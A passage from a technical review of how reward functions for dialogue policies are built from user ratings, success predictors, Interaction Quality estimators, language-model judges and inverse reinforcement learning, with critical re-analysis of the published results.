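where L is the number of turns, C is task completion, and P is the user's rating of how the system presented its results. In the dialogues that Rieser and Lemon print, a completed task earns 118 points, so a success is worth just under six turns, against 20 in the standard formula, and a confirmation question would have to raise the chance of success by 17 percentage points to be worth asking. A driver may really be that impatient, but the equation explained only 14 per cent of the variance in Task Ease, so the ratio is a loose estimate.

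Because P comes from a questionnaire, the system could not observe it during training. Rieser and Lemon therefore fitted curves that predict it from the number of items presented. For lists on the screen, the curve rises to a peak at about 15 items and then falls. For spoken lists, the score is negative for four or more items. Rieser and Lemon then trained a policy on about 20,000 dialogues with a user simulator that they had built from the same recordings.

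The rival policy imitated the average wizard. It spoke the results if there were fewer than four and otherwise put them on the screen. The researchers found no pattern in when the wizards chose to present results, so the policy presented them at random, in 48 per cent of cases. Seventeen people used both systems for six tasks each, typing their requests while they counted objects in a driving simulation.

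Rieser and Lemon report that the trained policy gained almost 18 times more reward than the imitation policy with these users. The trained policy averaged 37.6 points per dialogue and the imitation policy −628.2. A ratio between a positive and a negative number has no clear meaning, and they apparently divided the gap of 665.8 points by 37.6, which gives 17.7. That result depends on where the scale's zero is. The reward omits the regression's constant term, which is about 158 in the same units. Adding it to every dialogue's reward would not change the gap or the ranking of the two policies, but the gap would then be only 3.4 times the trained policy's average.

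The size of the gap also depends on the curve for screen lists. In one test dialogue, the imitation policy displayed 175 blues songs, and the reward was −6,577. The presentation terms account for about −6,550, as much as the penalty for 324 extra turns. The user gave ratings of 1 and 2 out of 7, but a rating cannot go below 1, whereas the curve keeps falling as lists get longer. On average, the trained policy saved less than one turn per dialogue, which was worth 16 points. Nearly all of the remaining 650 points of the gap must come from its shorter lists, which averaged 9 items on the screen, compared with 52 for the imitation policy.

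The users' ratings are better evidence, and they also favoured the trained policy. Task Ease rose from 4.78 to 5.51, the rating for timing from 4.42 to 5.36, and willingness to use the system in future from 3.86 to 4.68, all with p < 0.001. The average gain over all five questions was about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, which fits the "10% higher" that Rieser and Lemon report if they mean 10 per cent of the scale. In their conclusion they also give 49 per cent for Task Ease, but the means show a rise of 15 per cent. Women clearly preferred the trained policy, while men were more indifferent. Performance on the counting task did not differ significantly.

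These ratings show that training improved on average human behaviour under the experiment's constraints, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from fitting the reward to data. The study did not test a policy with a hand-written rule against showing a driver more than 15 songs, though such a rule would have removed the imitation policy's worst fault without any ratings.

Rieser and Lemon also tested the reward itself, which few researchers had done. They refitted the equation to the ratings from the final experiment, separately for each policy, and compared the results with the original. The weights below are on the scale of the ratings, so the original weights are a hundred times smaller here than in the reward.

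| Source of the ratings | Constant | Completion | Presentation | Each turn | Variance explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz study | 1.58 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 12% |
| Imitation policy | 3.50 | none | 0.54 | −0.34 | 55% |
| Trained policy | 3.80 | none | 0.49 | −0.36 | 48% |

Each coefficient has the same sign in every equation that includes it, and task completion dropped out because users finished almost every task in the final experiment. The two later equations are nearly identical. Rieser and Lemon conclude that the reward is relatively stable, but that applies mainly to the two policies rated by the same 17 people. A point of presentation quality was worth less than half a turn in the equation used for training and about one and a half turns in the later ones. Rieser and Lemon call the Wizard-of-Oz version a first estimate and consider the later ones more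 reliable.

They also report that the original equation's typical prediction error was only 16 per cent of the largest possible error, despite the poor fit. Most of this apparent accuracy reflects how little the ratings varied, since an equation that explains 12 per cent of the variance has a typical error only about 6 per cent smaller than guessing the average rating every time. The better fit of the later equations also calls for some caution, because Presentation quality and Task Ease came from the same questionnaire, and a user in a good mood may have rated both higher.

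### Dividing a rating among the steps of a dialogue

El Asri and colleagues proposed two algorithms that turn scores for whole dialogues into rewards for individual steps. They describe the scores as coming from experts, but tested the algorithms on 740 dialogues that users had rated from −1 to 1. The system booked technician appointments for people with faulty landlines. A call had up to eight decision points, such as asking for a date or announcing that the date was taken.

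Their reward-shaping algorithm estimates a value V(s) for each state from the ratings of the dialogues that passed through it. It uses a coarse description of the dialogue with only a few states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns γV(s′) − V(s), and the dialogue also receives V(s₀) at the start. Suppose γ is 1, and the values are 0.3 at the start of a call, 0.5 once the caller has proposed a date and 0.7 when the booking is made. The call earns 0.3, then 0.2, then another 0.2, a total of 0.7. In general, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues, and the return is

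$$\gamma^{T}\,V(s_T)$$

where s_T is the final state and T is the time at which the dialogue reaches it. The theorem concerns additions to an existing reward. Here there is no other reward, so the value of the final state has to carry the whole rating. El Asri and colleagues point out the danger: if the final state says little about how good the dialogue was, training has no basis for preferring one policy to another. They therefore made the final states more informative, for instance by separating short calls without an appointment from long ones.

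The distance-minimisation algorithm skips the values of states and looks directly for a reward wᵢ for each kind of step i. Let Φᵢ(D) be the number of times that step occurs in dialogue D, with later occurrences discounted, and let P(D) be the user's rating. The algorithm finds the rewards that minimise

$$\sum_{l}\left(\sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(D_l)-P(D_l)\right)^2$$

This is ordinary least squares, and setting its derivatives to zero gives a system of linear equations:

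$$\left(\sum_l \Phi(D_l)\,\Phi(D_l)^{\top}\right)w=\sum_l P(D_l)\,\Phi(D_l)$$

The equations have a single solution only if the effects of different steps can be separated in the data. This was not possible in the appointment system, because one decision point always led back to another, so certain steps always occurred together. If two such steps together add 0.4 to a rating, rewards of 0.2 and 0.2 fit the data as well as rewards of 10 and −9.6. El Asri and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which favours the even split.

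They fitted both algorithms to 540 dialogues and compared the resulting returns with the users' ratings of the other 200. The average difference was 0.31 for reward shaping and 0.29 for distance minimisation. They then replaced the users' ratings with a formula that gave 2 points for completing the task and subtracted 0.03 for each time-out, 0.05 for each speech-recognition rejection and 0.01 for each turn. The average differences fell to 0.03 and 0.07, respectively. The formula depended on the same kinds of features as the states, so the algorithms could reproduce it closely. This suggests that most of the larger error came from information missing from the states and from noise in the ratings. The paper does not report the error from predicting the average rating for every call, so it is hard to judge how good an error of 0.3 is.

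Some of the worst errors occurred when callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and rated the call very low. The system recorded only that the call had ended in a booking, which usually meant a satisfied caller, so both algorithms gave these calls a high return. Suppose 80 of 100 booked calls are rated 0.8 and the other 20 are rated −0.6. A reward that cannot distinguish them does best by predicting the average, 0.52, for all of them. It then overrates each unwanted appointment by 1.12 and underrates each good one by 0.28. El Asri and colleagues saw errors in both directions. More ratings would not correct this unless the system also recorded whether the date suited the caller.

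Similarly, the algorithms misjudged every call in which the user hung up, until the researchers gave such calls their own final state. This fix works for a service whose callers all want an appointment, but not for an airline's booking line, where some callers only want to know a price.

El Asri and colleagues left policy training to future work, so their results concern only how well the rewards match the ratings. They also question whether a numerical match is the right aim. A reward that ranks dialogues as the users did might be more useful than one that is close to the ratings on average but gets the order wrong.

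### Whether satisfaction is a weighted sum

PARADISE treats performance as a linear function of task completion and dialogue costs. El Asri and colleagues cite Lars Bo Larsen's 2003 objection that neither theory nor experiment had justified that form. A linear function implies that the fiftieth turn lowers the score as much as the fifth, and that completing the task adds the same amount after a smooth call as after an infuriating one, neither of which is obviously true of callers.

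Larsen (2003) had also applied PARADISE himself, in *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, to part of a collection of more than 700 calls by 310 users to a Danish home-banking service. An equation with just recognition and task success explained 51 per cent of the variance in users' attitudes, which he considered comparable to American results. A linear equation can thus be a useful approximation for the calls it was fitted to, even without a theory behind it. A reward also has to work for dialogues that may be quite unlike those calls, because training searches for new policies that could produce them.

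Replacing the straight line with a curve does not remove this difficulty. Rieser and Lemon's screen-list curve allows for a list being either too short or too long, which no linear term could do, but it is also the part of their reward that produced −6,577. El Asri and colleagues included features such as the number of turns in the state description and estimated a value for each state, so a feature can matter more in some situations than in others. However, every added distinction leaves fewer rated dialogues per state, and two kinds of call that end in the same state still share a value.

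The satisfaction score also has weaknesses. *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* (Larsen, 2003) found that researchers mostly assembled their questionnaires ad hoc and rarely validated them, even when they used PARADISE. Larsen did test the home-banking questionnaire and found it valid and reliable. Another weakness is that a total combining ease of finding a message with clarity of the synthetic voice partly measures something a dialogue policy cannot change.

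The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as still a common baseline, but too simple for more sophisticated chatbots and much less used in practice. The method works best when designers can list in advance the events that might please or annoy a user, as with a timetable service, where most of these events are easy to count.

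## Predicting success or satisfaction so that users are asked less often

PARADISE turns users' ratings into a reward, but someone still has to collect the ratings, and a system that keeps learning after launch constantly needs new ones. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers tried to replace most of the questions to users with predictions. A model estimates from the course of a dialogue how the user would have answered, and the reward uses this estimate instead of the answer.

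### What it costs to ask

Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, write that users often hang up once they have the information they need, such as a phone number, without saying whether the dialogue succeeded, and that those who do answer may misreport out of politeness. Paid participants stay to the end, but some worry that their answers will affect their payment. Politeness and worry about payment probably both bias the answers towards "success", and averaging over many dialogues does not remove this bias.

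In the 2016 Cambridge experiment, keeping only the dialogues for which the key and the user agreed meant discarding about 200 of 700. A similar experiment a year earlier had needed about 850 paid dialogues to get 500 usable ones. The 2016 results suggest that this filtering had little benefit. Late in training, users rated 85.0 per cent of the dialogues as successful when the policy had learned only from the filtered set, and 90.7 per cent when it had learned from every user's answer, right or wrong.

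People find comparing easier than scoring, so asking users to compare dialogues might get more reliable answers. In 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues had users rank pairs of dialogues. Su and colleagues describe that work and consider the method costly and hard to scale. Raters of today's assistants can compare two written replies fairly quickly, but comparing two phone calls means listening to both, and the caller has taken part in only one of them.

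### A success predictor trained on simulated users

Researchers always know the goal of a simulated user. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained several policies with an agenda-based simulator and used this goal to label each dialogue a success or a failure. They then trained a neural network to predict the labels without access to the goal.

The network receives 617 numbers for each turn. Of these, 575 describe the system's belief state, and the rest encode the user's and the system's latest actions and the turn number. The network is recurrent, so it keeps a summary of the dialogue and updates it after every turn. When the dialogue ends, it converts the summary into a probability of success. If the probability is above 0.5, the policy earns the usual 20 points, minus one per turn.

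The network can learn to recognise success without knowing what the user wanted because simulated users mention everything in their goal. In the training data, a dialogue therefore meets the goal exactly when the system supplies everything the user asked for, and the dialogue itself contains evidence of that. Su and colleagues expected the network to apply the same test to dialogues with people. For the dialogue about Cote, in which the user never asked for the address, it should therefore predict success, in agreement with the user. Speech recognition errors are harder for the network to handle. If the recogniser mistakes "north" for "south" with high confidence, the network's input looks much like that from a caller who wanted the south.

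Trained on 18,000 simulated dialogues, the recurrent network and a rival design both classified over 93 per cent of new simulated dialogues correctly. Training on 1,000 dialogues lowered the accuracy somewhat, and the recurrent network did better with the smaller set. Su and colleagues then used the recurrent network to train policies with people recruited online, and compared these with policies trained on the filtered dialogues. They trained three policies of each kind on 500 usable dialogues and tested each policy in 100 more.

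| Users' ratings in the test | Filtered dialogues | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues rated successful | 84.9% (± 2.2) | 89.5% (± 1.7) |
| Quality, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 (± 0.09) | 3.94 (± 0.07) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Both differences are about one and a half times their standard errors, so chance could explain them. The result still matters in practice because the predictor did at least about as well, used every dialogue, and didn't need anyone to check a key or ask a question during training.

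The predictor depends on how closely simulated dialogues resemble real ones, and the 2018 paper shows that failed dialogues differed. Successful dialogues were short and clear in both cases, but when a dialogue was failing, simulated users mostly continued until the system cut them off after 30 turns, whereas people hung up as soon as they lost patience. A network trained mainly on long failures could easily misclassify a call abandoned after four turns as a quick success, and the policy would then earn 16 points for a failed dialogue.

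The original network was also specific to its subject, because the belief state listed kinds of food and parts of Cambridge. In the later version, Su and colleagues replaced each slot's list of probabilities with a single number measuring the system's uncertainty about it. This reduced the input from 617 numbers to 74 with only a slight loss of accuracy, and in principle allowed the same predictor to be used for hotels.

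### A reward model with a rule for when to ask

In 2016, Su and colleagues avoided relying on a simulator by developing a reward model that learns from users while they talk to the system. The system asks users for feedback only when the model's prediction is uncertain, a technique called active learning.

To let the model compare dialogues of different lengths, a neural network called an encoder first condenses each one into a list of 64 numbers, its embedding. A second network tries to reconstruct the original turns from the embedding alone, and training the two together makes the embedding retain the main features of the dialogue. This step uses no success labels, so the reward model started without any, but it does require recorded dialogues. The researchers used 8,565 from earlier trials with paid users.

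Dialogues with similar embeddings should have similar chances of success. The researchers expressed this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes a prediction for a new case from nearby known cases and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It assigns each dialogue d a hidden score f(d), where a higher score means a better chance of success. The following function determines how closely the scores of two dialogues are related:

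$$k(d,d')=a^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)+\sigma_n^2\,\delta_{dd'}$$

Here ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the embeddings, a sets how much the scores vary overall, and ℓ sets how quickly the relation weakens with distance. The first term falls to 61 per cent of its maximum at a distance of ℓ and to about 1 per cent at 3ℓ. In the second term, which represents noise, δ is 1 when a dialogue is compared with itself and 0 otherwise (the paper leaves this condition implicit), so σₙ² allows two nearly identical dialogues to receive different ratings. If one careless user reports a failure and ten others report success after much the same conversation, the model can treat the report of failure as noise.

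For a new dialogue, the Gaussian process gives the hidden score's mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}\mid d)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose μ is 1.5. If the model has seen many similar dialogues and σ² is 0.25, the probability is 91 per cent. If it has seen few and σ² is 3, the probability is only 77 per cent.

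The system asks the user whether the dialogue succeeded only if this probability is between 15 and 85 per cent. In the example, it would ask in the second case but not in the first. It uses the answer in the reward and adds it to the model's data. Outside this range, it uses the prediction instead. At the start, when the model has no data, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, and it narrows to its final width over the first 50 dialogues.

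Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, for 850 dialogues each. The system requested feedback 454 times in all, or about 150 times per policy, whereas training a policy directly on users' answers requires feedback after every dialogue. The next table shows how often users rated dialogues successful at two stages of training.

| Source of the reward | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
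|---|---|---|
| Filtered dialogues | 85.0% (± 2.1) | not continued |
| Predictor trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0% (± 1.8) | not continued |
| Every user's answer | 90.7% (± 1.7) | 87.1% (± 1.0) |
| Gaussian process with active learning | 91.7% (± 1.6) | 90.9% (± 0.9) |

Between dialogues 400 and 500, the last three rows do not differ significantly. After that, the policies trained with the Gaussian process led those trained on every answer by a significant 3.8 percentage points. The measure of success was the users' own answer, which the latter policies were trained to improve, so the measure did not favour the Gaussian process. Su and colleagues attribute the lead to the noise term. However, their standard errors match what one would get by treating all 1,050 dialogues in each group as independent. Each group contained only three policies, so one unlucky training run could account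 for much of the difference.

The reward model was much better at recognising successes than failures. The system did not request feedback in 2,096 of the dialogues, but the researchers collected users' ratings anyway, and users rated 204 of these dialogues as failures. The model identified 52 per cent of the failures, so the policy received 20 points for each of the other 98 or so. The model's overall accuracy was about 95 per cent, but always predicting success would have achieved 90. Su and colleagues attribute the missed failures to imbalanced data, since an improving policy produces fewer and fewer failures for the model to learn from.

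A reward model that misses failures gives the policy less reward for preventing them. If it detects only 52 per cent of failures, preventing one is worth on average 10.4 points instead of 20. A confirmation question must then lower the chance of failure by 9.6 percentage points, rather than 5, to justify asking it, so the policy would skip questions that it should ask.

This calculation assumes that the model misses all kinds of failure equally often. If it always misses one kind, such as recommending a restaurant in the wrong price range, training does not discourage that error, and may even reinforce it if it shortens the call. Active learning does not correct the mistake, because the system asks users only when the prediction is uncertain, and the model makes these wrong predictions with high confidence. Asking users after a small random sample of the other dialogues would reveal such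 errors, but would add a few more questions.

Some of the 98 may not have been real failures. The users' answers were unreliable, which is why the model had a noise term, and a good call would also count as a missed failure if the participant pressed the wrong button afterwards. The policies reached a success rate of 91 per cent, so missing failures did not ruin learning in this simple task. It could do more harm in a task where most early dialogues fail in varied ways.

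### Interaction Quality

A success predictor gives the same bonus to a smooth call and an infuriating one if both succeed. Alexander Schmitt and Stefan Ultes developed a finer measure called Interaction Quality. Experts listen to a recorded dialogue and, after every turn, rate its quality so far from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Their scores correlate strongly with users' ratings and vary less than those of users, who may rate similar calls very differently. But experts can only guess at some things that affect a user's satisfaction, such as how urgently the caller needed a bus.

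The recordings came from Let's Go, a public telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Three experts scored each of the 4,885 turns in 200 calls, and the median score became the turn's label. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained an estimator on these labels in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017). They point out that 200 annotated dialogues are far fewer than the 1,000 that success predictors typically need. The comparison is less favourable if one counts judgements, because the experts made 14,655 of them, while a simulator can label 1,000 dialogues for success automatically.

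The estimator uses 16 features, including whether speech recognition succeeded, the recogniser's confidence score, whether the system repeated its previous question, and how often such things happened in the last three exchanges and in the whole call. Because none of the features is specific to buses, an estimator trained on bus enquiries can score a conversation about hotels or laptops without new annotations.

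To turn the estimate into a reward, Ultes and colleagues kept the usual formula and replaced the success bonus:

$$R_{IQ}=-T+5\,(iq-1)$$

T is the number of turns, and iq is the estimated Interaction Quality at the end of the dialogue. The top score earns 20 points, the same as a success, and the lowest earns none. Each step on the scale is worth five turns. The researchers chose this rate to match earlier rewards and did not fit it to data. The formula penalises length twice, once through T and again through the estimator, which uses the number of exchanges as a feature.

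Two successful dialogues in the paper show what the new reward changes. In the first, which had an estimated score of 1, the system greeted the caller twice and asked about the price range three times in a row. In the second, which had an estimated score of 4, the system confirmed the kind of food more than once but otherwise made progress. If each user utterance counts as a turn, the rewards are as follows.

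| Dialogue | Turns | Estimated quality | Reward based on success | Reward based on Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | 7 | 1 | 13 | −7 |
| Steady progress | 6 | 4 | 14 | 9 |

The success reward separates the two calls by one point, and the Interaction Quality reward by 16.

The estimator makes many mistakes. Ultes and colleagues report an unweighted average recall of 0.55, which means it gave the right score 55 per cent of the time, averaged over the five possible scores. Guessing would achieve 20 per cent, and humans achieve 69 per cent. The estimate was at most one step off in 89 per cent of cases. A one-step error changes the reward by five points, as much as five extra turns would, in conversations that mostly last between four and nine turns, though the researchers write that such an error has little effect on the reward.

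Even these figures were too high, according to Ultes (2020) in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, because earlier tests had put turns from the same call in both the training set and the test set. Two successive turns of a call share almost their whole history, so an estimator can do well by memorising the call. A new neural network tested this way scored 0.78, well above the human level. When Ultes kept each call entirely in one set, the network's score fell to 0.53 and the older estimator's fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The best network in the stricter test was a BiLSTM, which processes the turns in both directions, with a mechanism for giving important turns more weight. It scored 0.54 and was at most one step off in 94 per cent of cases.

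### Satisfaction rewards against success rewards

Four studies each trained one policy on estimated Interaction Quality and another on task success. All four used simulated users, and one also used people. *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, by Ultes, Miehle and Minker, tested a simplified reward that gave 20 points if the final quality score was at least 4. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, by Lina Rojas-Barahona, estimated Interaction Quality from the words of the dialogue. The table gives the percentage of simulated dialogues that succeeded. The error rates are the proportion of user inputs that the simulator garbled, and the rows for five domains are averages over laptops and the restaurants and hotels of two cities.

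| Study | Simulated task | Trained on success | Trained on Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultes and colleagues, simplified reward | Bus times | 45 | 56 |
| Ultes and colleagues, five-step reward | Five domains, no errors | 93 | 94 |
| | Five domains, 30% errors | 58 | 53 |
| Ultes, BiLSTM | Five domains, no errors | 98 | 98 |
| | Five domains, 30% errors | 83 | 82 |
| Rojas-Barahona | Bus times, four constraints | 99 | 99 |
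| | Bus times, six constraints | 81 | 97 |
| | Cambridge restaurants | 99 | 44 |

When the simulator introduced no errors, policies trained with a reward that had no information about the user's goal met that goal about as often as policies trained on success itself. The main exceptions are in Rojas-Barahona's results. The 11-point lead in the first row was not statistically significant because the five training runs for each reward differed widely.

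Noise made the satisfaction reward less reliable. In the 2017 study with five domains, the satisfaction reward significantly lowered success in the Cambridge restaurant task at the highest error rate, from 84 to 76 per cent. In a domain labelled TV, which the results list but the text does not discuss, it did significantly worse even without errors (86 against 92 per cent). Ultes and colleagues suggest that in a noisy call, a successful dialogue full of misunderstandings earns hardly more satisfaction than a failed one. They propose combining success and satisfaction.

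In the BiLSTM study, the gap shrank to about a point and dialogues were somewhat shorter. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the better estimator, because the simulated conditions must have changed in other ways too. At the same nominal error rate of 30 per cent, policies trained on success averaged 58 per cent in the earlier study and 83 per cent in the later one. That difference is far larger than any average difference between the two rewards.

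In nearly every comparison by Ultes and his colleagues, the policies trained on satisfaction achieved higher average Interaction Quality. This is weak evidence that users would be more satisfied, because the scores came from the same kind of estimator that supplied the reward.

Rojas-Barahona used words instead of speech features because commercial speech recognisers often return only a transcript, and text chatbots have no recogniser. Her quality estimator learned from 400 annotated bus calls. With six constraints to fill, training on its scores instead of a success reward raised the success rate from 81 to 97 per cent. The size of this gap is surprising, since the success reward targets success directly. It probably arose because success bonuses are sparse and the policy had only 1,000 dialogues in which to learn. A quality score can be higher for a smooth failure than for a chaotic one,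 so the policy can improve before it first succeeds. With much longer training, the gap might well have closed.

The same estimator failed badly when she applied it to conversations about restaurants. The average success rate was 44 per cent and varied greatly between runs, compared with 99 per cent for the success reward. The estimator had learned how satisfying and unsatisfying conversations about buses are worded, and this did not carry over to restaurants. The cruder estimators transferred better because they used features such as repeated questions, which mean much the same in both tasks.

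The human trial covered only the Cambridge restaurant guide. Ultes and colleagues recruited people online and trained two policies for each of three rewards. The first reward used task success, with the filter that requires the key and the user to agree. The second used estimated Interaction Quality, and the third replaced that estimate in the formula with a satisfaction rating from 1 to 6 that users gave after each call. All three rewards led to similar success rates. Users were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on estimated quality than with those trained on success, and slightly more satisfied still with those trained on users' ratings. The paper shows these differences only as learning curves, without significance tests, and two policies per reward are too few to tell whether such small differences are real.

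The trial therefore suggests that, for a simple task, an estimator trained on another service's calls can replace both the key and the question to users without an obvious loss. It did not produce better policies than asking every user, so its benefit is that users are asked less often. Ultes thought people were unlikely to respond very differently to the BiLSTM version, but he did not test it with them.

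### Estimators built on language models

The features that made Interaction Quality portable mostly describe trouble with speech recognition. A text-based assistant that plans holidays can disappoint its user even if it understands every word, for example by ignoring the budget. Assessing this requires understanding the text, and since about 2023 researchers have mainly used language models to do it.

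Simply prompting a language model does not work especially well. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted satisfaction relatively poorly, even with three examples in the prompt. The paper's own system, PRAISE, did better on most measures by relating what users say to short descriptions of user behaviour, such as thanking the assistant for an alternative suggestion or declining with "No". A developer can look up which descriptions led to a prediction. Both GPT models are old, but newer work has found a similar weakness.

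*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic scores for replies with ratings from the users who received them. Ninety users, mostly students, planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study in Chinese and rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, scored the same replies. The table shows the correlation with the users' ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and an F1 score for detecting replies that users rated 3 or lower. The F1 score is high only if the method finds most of these replies and raises few false alarms.

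| Method | Correlation | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Language model with a few examples | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| The same user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and 0.36 for 13 per cent. To build the memory, the language model compares replies that the user rated 3 with those rated 4, and those rated 4 with those rated 5, and writes down what made the difference. A further step adjusts the new scores so that their distribution matches that of the user's past ratings. In a test with 20 of the users, replacing Qwen3-8B with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation modestly, to 0.42.

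In the third row of the table, reusing an old rating from the same person, without assessing the new reply, came close to the best method on correlation. Much of the predictable variation evidently comes from how strictly each person rates. Knowing a person's strictness makes the predictions more accurate, but it does little for a dialogue policy, which has to learn which of two replies the same person would prefer. The F1 score is closer to what a policy needs, and the memory did clearly better on it than old ratings. Its score was still only 0.37, so it missed a large share of the disappointing replies, raised many false alarms, or both.

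The memory also requires each user to have rated earlier conversations, so users must still be asked for ratings. The adjustment step ranks a whole group of replies before it assigns their final scores, so a developer could not use it unchanged to reward each reply as it appears. Wang and colleagues recommend their evaluator for screening assistants before a user study, but warn against substituting it for users' feedback.

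Language models agree with people more often when they compare two dialogues. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4 judged which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying, and paid annotators did the same for 175 pairs. The models agreed with the annotators in 76 per cent of cases when ties were left out, while two annotators agreed with each other in 65 per cent. With ties included, the figures were 59 and 47 per cent. The annotators were onlookers guessing what somebody else would prefer, so the result shows that language models can reproduce a typical onlooker's view, which may differ from the user's own, rather than that they predict users' satisfaction better than people do.

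Users' ratings are an uncertain standard too. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people right after they had used an assistant and also collected an explicit rating. The ratings were much more lenient than the interview comments, and correlated only weakly with the sentiment that the language model found in those comments. An estimator that reproduced the ratings perfectly would therefore miss complaints that the same users made in the interviews.

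Users also disagree with one another, and an estimator fitted to everyone's ratings tends to reflect the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes sorting users into two groups by preference and training a separate model for each. The language model infers what the user wanted and which strategy the reply followed, such as asking a question or reflecting the user's feelings, and then predicts the rating. The predicted rating for the same reply can therefore differ between a user who wants advice and one who wants sympathy. With only two groups, though, predictions for a user who fits neither will still be based on other people's preferences.

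## Inferring a reward from expert demonstrations

Success predictors and satisfaction estimators still need a user, an annotator or a simulator that knows the goal to rate some dialogues. A company with a call centre may have no such ratings but thousands of recordings of skilled staff. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain how the staff behave in these recordings. Developers can then train a policy on the inferred reward, including for situations the staff never faced.

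### Two rewards for one dialogue

The basic requirement, which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, state in a similar form, is that the expert should earn at least as much as anyone else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[R(\tau)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, τ is a dialogue and R(τ) is its return. This requirement is weak, because a reward of zero for everything meets it by giving every policy the same return.

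Suppose a caller on a bad line asks for a restaurant in the north. If the expert searches at once, the dialogue takes two turns and has an 80 per cent chance of success. Confirming the area first takes a third turn and raises the chance to 95 per cent. The expert confirms. The following two rewards both explain that choice.

| Reward | Confirm first | Search at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for success, −1 per turn | 0.95 × 20 − 3 = 16 | 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 |
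| 2 for confirming the area, −1 per turn | 2 − 3 = −1 | −2 |

The two rewards lead to different behaviour on a clear line, where confirming would raise the chance of success only from 99 to 99.5 per cent. A policy trained on the success reward would search at once, because the expected return is 17.8 for searching at once and 16.9 for confirming first. A policy trained on the confirmation reward would still confirm, because it is rewarded for confirming even when that barely improves the chance of success. The recording from the bad line is consistent with both rewards, so it cannot be used to tell which is right.

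Recordings of other situations can narrow the range of possible rewards. If the reward consists of a success bonus b and −1 per turn, the first recording implies that 0.15b is more than 1, so b is more than 6.7. Suppose the same expert skips the confirmation when it would raise the chance of success from 97 to 99 per cent. Then 0.02b is less than 1, so b is below 50, and the confirmation reward no longer fits. A hundred more recordings from equally bad lines would not have narrowed the range. Some rewards cannot be told apart however varied the recordings are. For example, a potential-based shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from even a perfect expert's behaviour whether the reward contains one.

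### The maximum-entropy formulation

Human experts are not consistent. The same person may confirm the area on one call and forget to on the next, and then no sensible reward makes every recorded choice the best one. Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this in 2008 by assuming that better dialogues are more probable, without being certain. As Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, present it, the probability of a dialogue is

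$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}$$

where the sum Z runs over all possible dialogues and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dialogues with equal returns are equally probable, and an extra point makes a dialogue about 2.7 times as probable. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form for two replies. The name "maximum entropy" refers to a property of this distribution: among all those with the same average return, it is the most spread out, so it assumes no preferences beyond the ones in the reward.

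If the two courses of action in the restaurant example are the only options, the formula can be applied to their expected returns. Under the success reward, the expected return is 2 points higher for confirming, so the formula predicts that the expert will confirm in 88 per cent of such calls. Under the confirmation reward, the difference is 1 point and the prediction is 73 per cent. A reward of zero predicts 50 per cent. If the recordings show confirmations in 88 of 100 calls, the success reward fits best, but a confirmation reward that gave 3 points for confirming instead of 2 would fit just as well. The formula fixes the scale of the reward and excludes the useless zero reward, but what the expert was trying to achieve remains ambiguous.

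To fit a reward with adjustable weights ω, the algorithm makes the recorded dialogues as probable as possible. It changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{experts}}\left[\nabla_\omega R_\omega(\tau)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\left[\nabla_\omega R_\omega(\tau)\right]$$

The first term raises the reward for what the experts did, and the second lowers it for the behavior the current reward predicts. For example, if one weight is the number of points per confirmation, it rises while the experts confirm more often on average than the formula predicts, and stops when the two averages agree.

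The second term requires an average over every possible dialogue. The system that Hou and colleagues trained chose among 300 actions, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences of system actions over eight turns, even without counting what the user might do. Li and colleagues describe a 2016 solution by Finn, Levine and Abbeel that estimates Z from a sample. A policy trained on the current reward generates the dialogues, and each one is weighted in proportion to e^R divided by the probability that the policy would produce it. Whenever the reward changes, the policy must be trained further and used to generate new dialogues, so training alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy. Most later work on dialogue has this structure.

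### Wizards as experts

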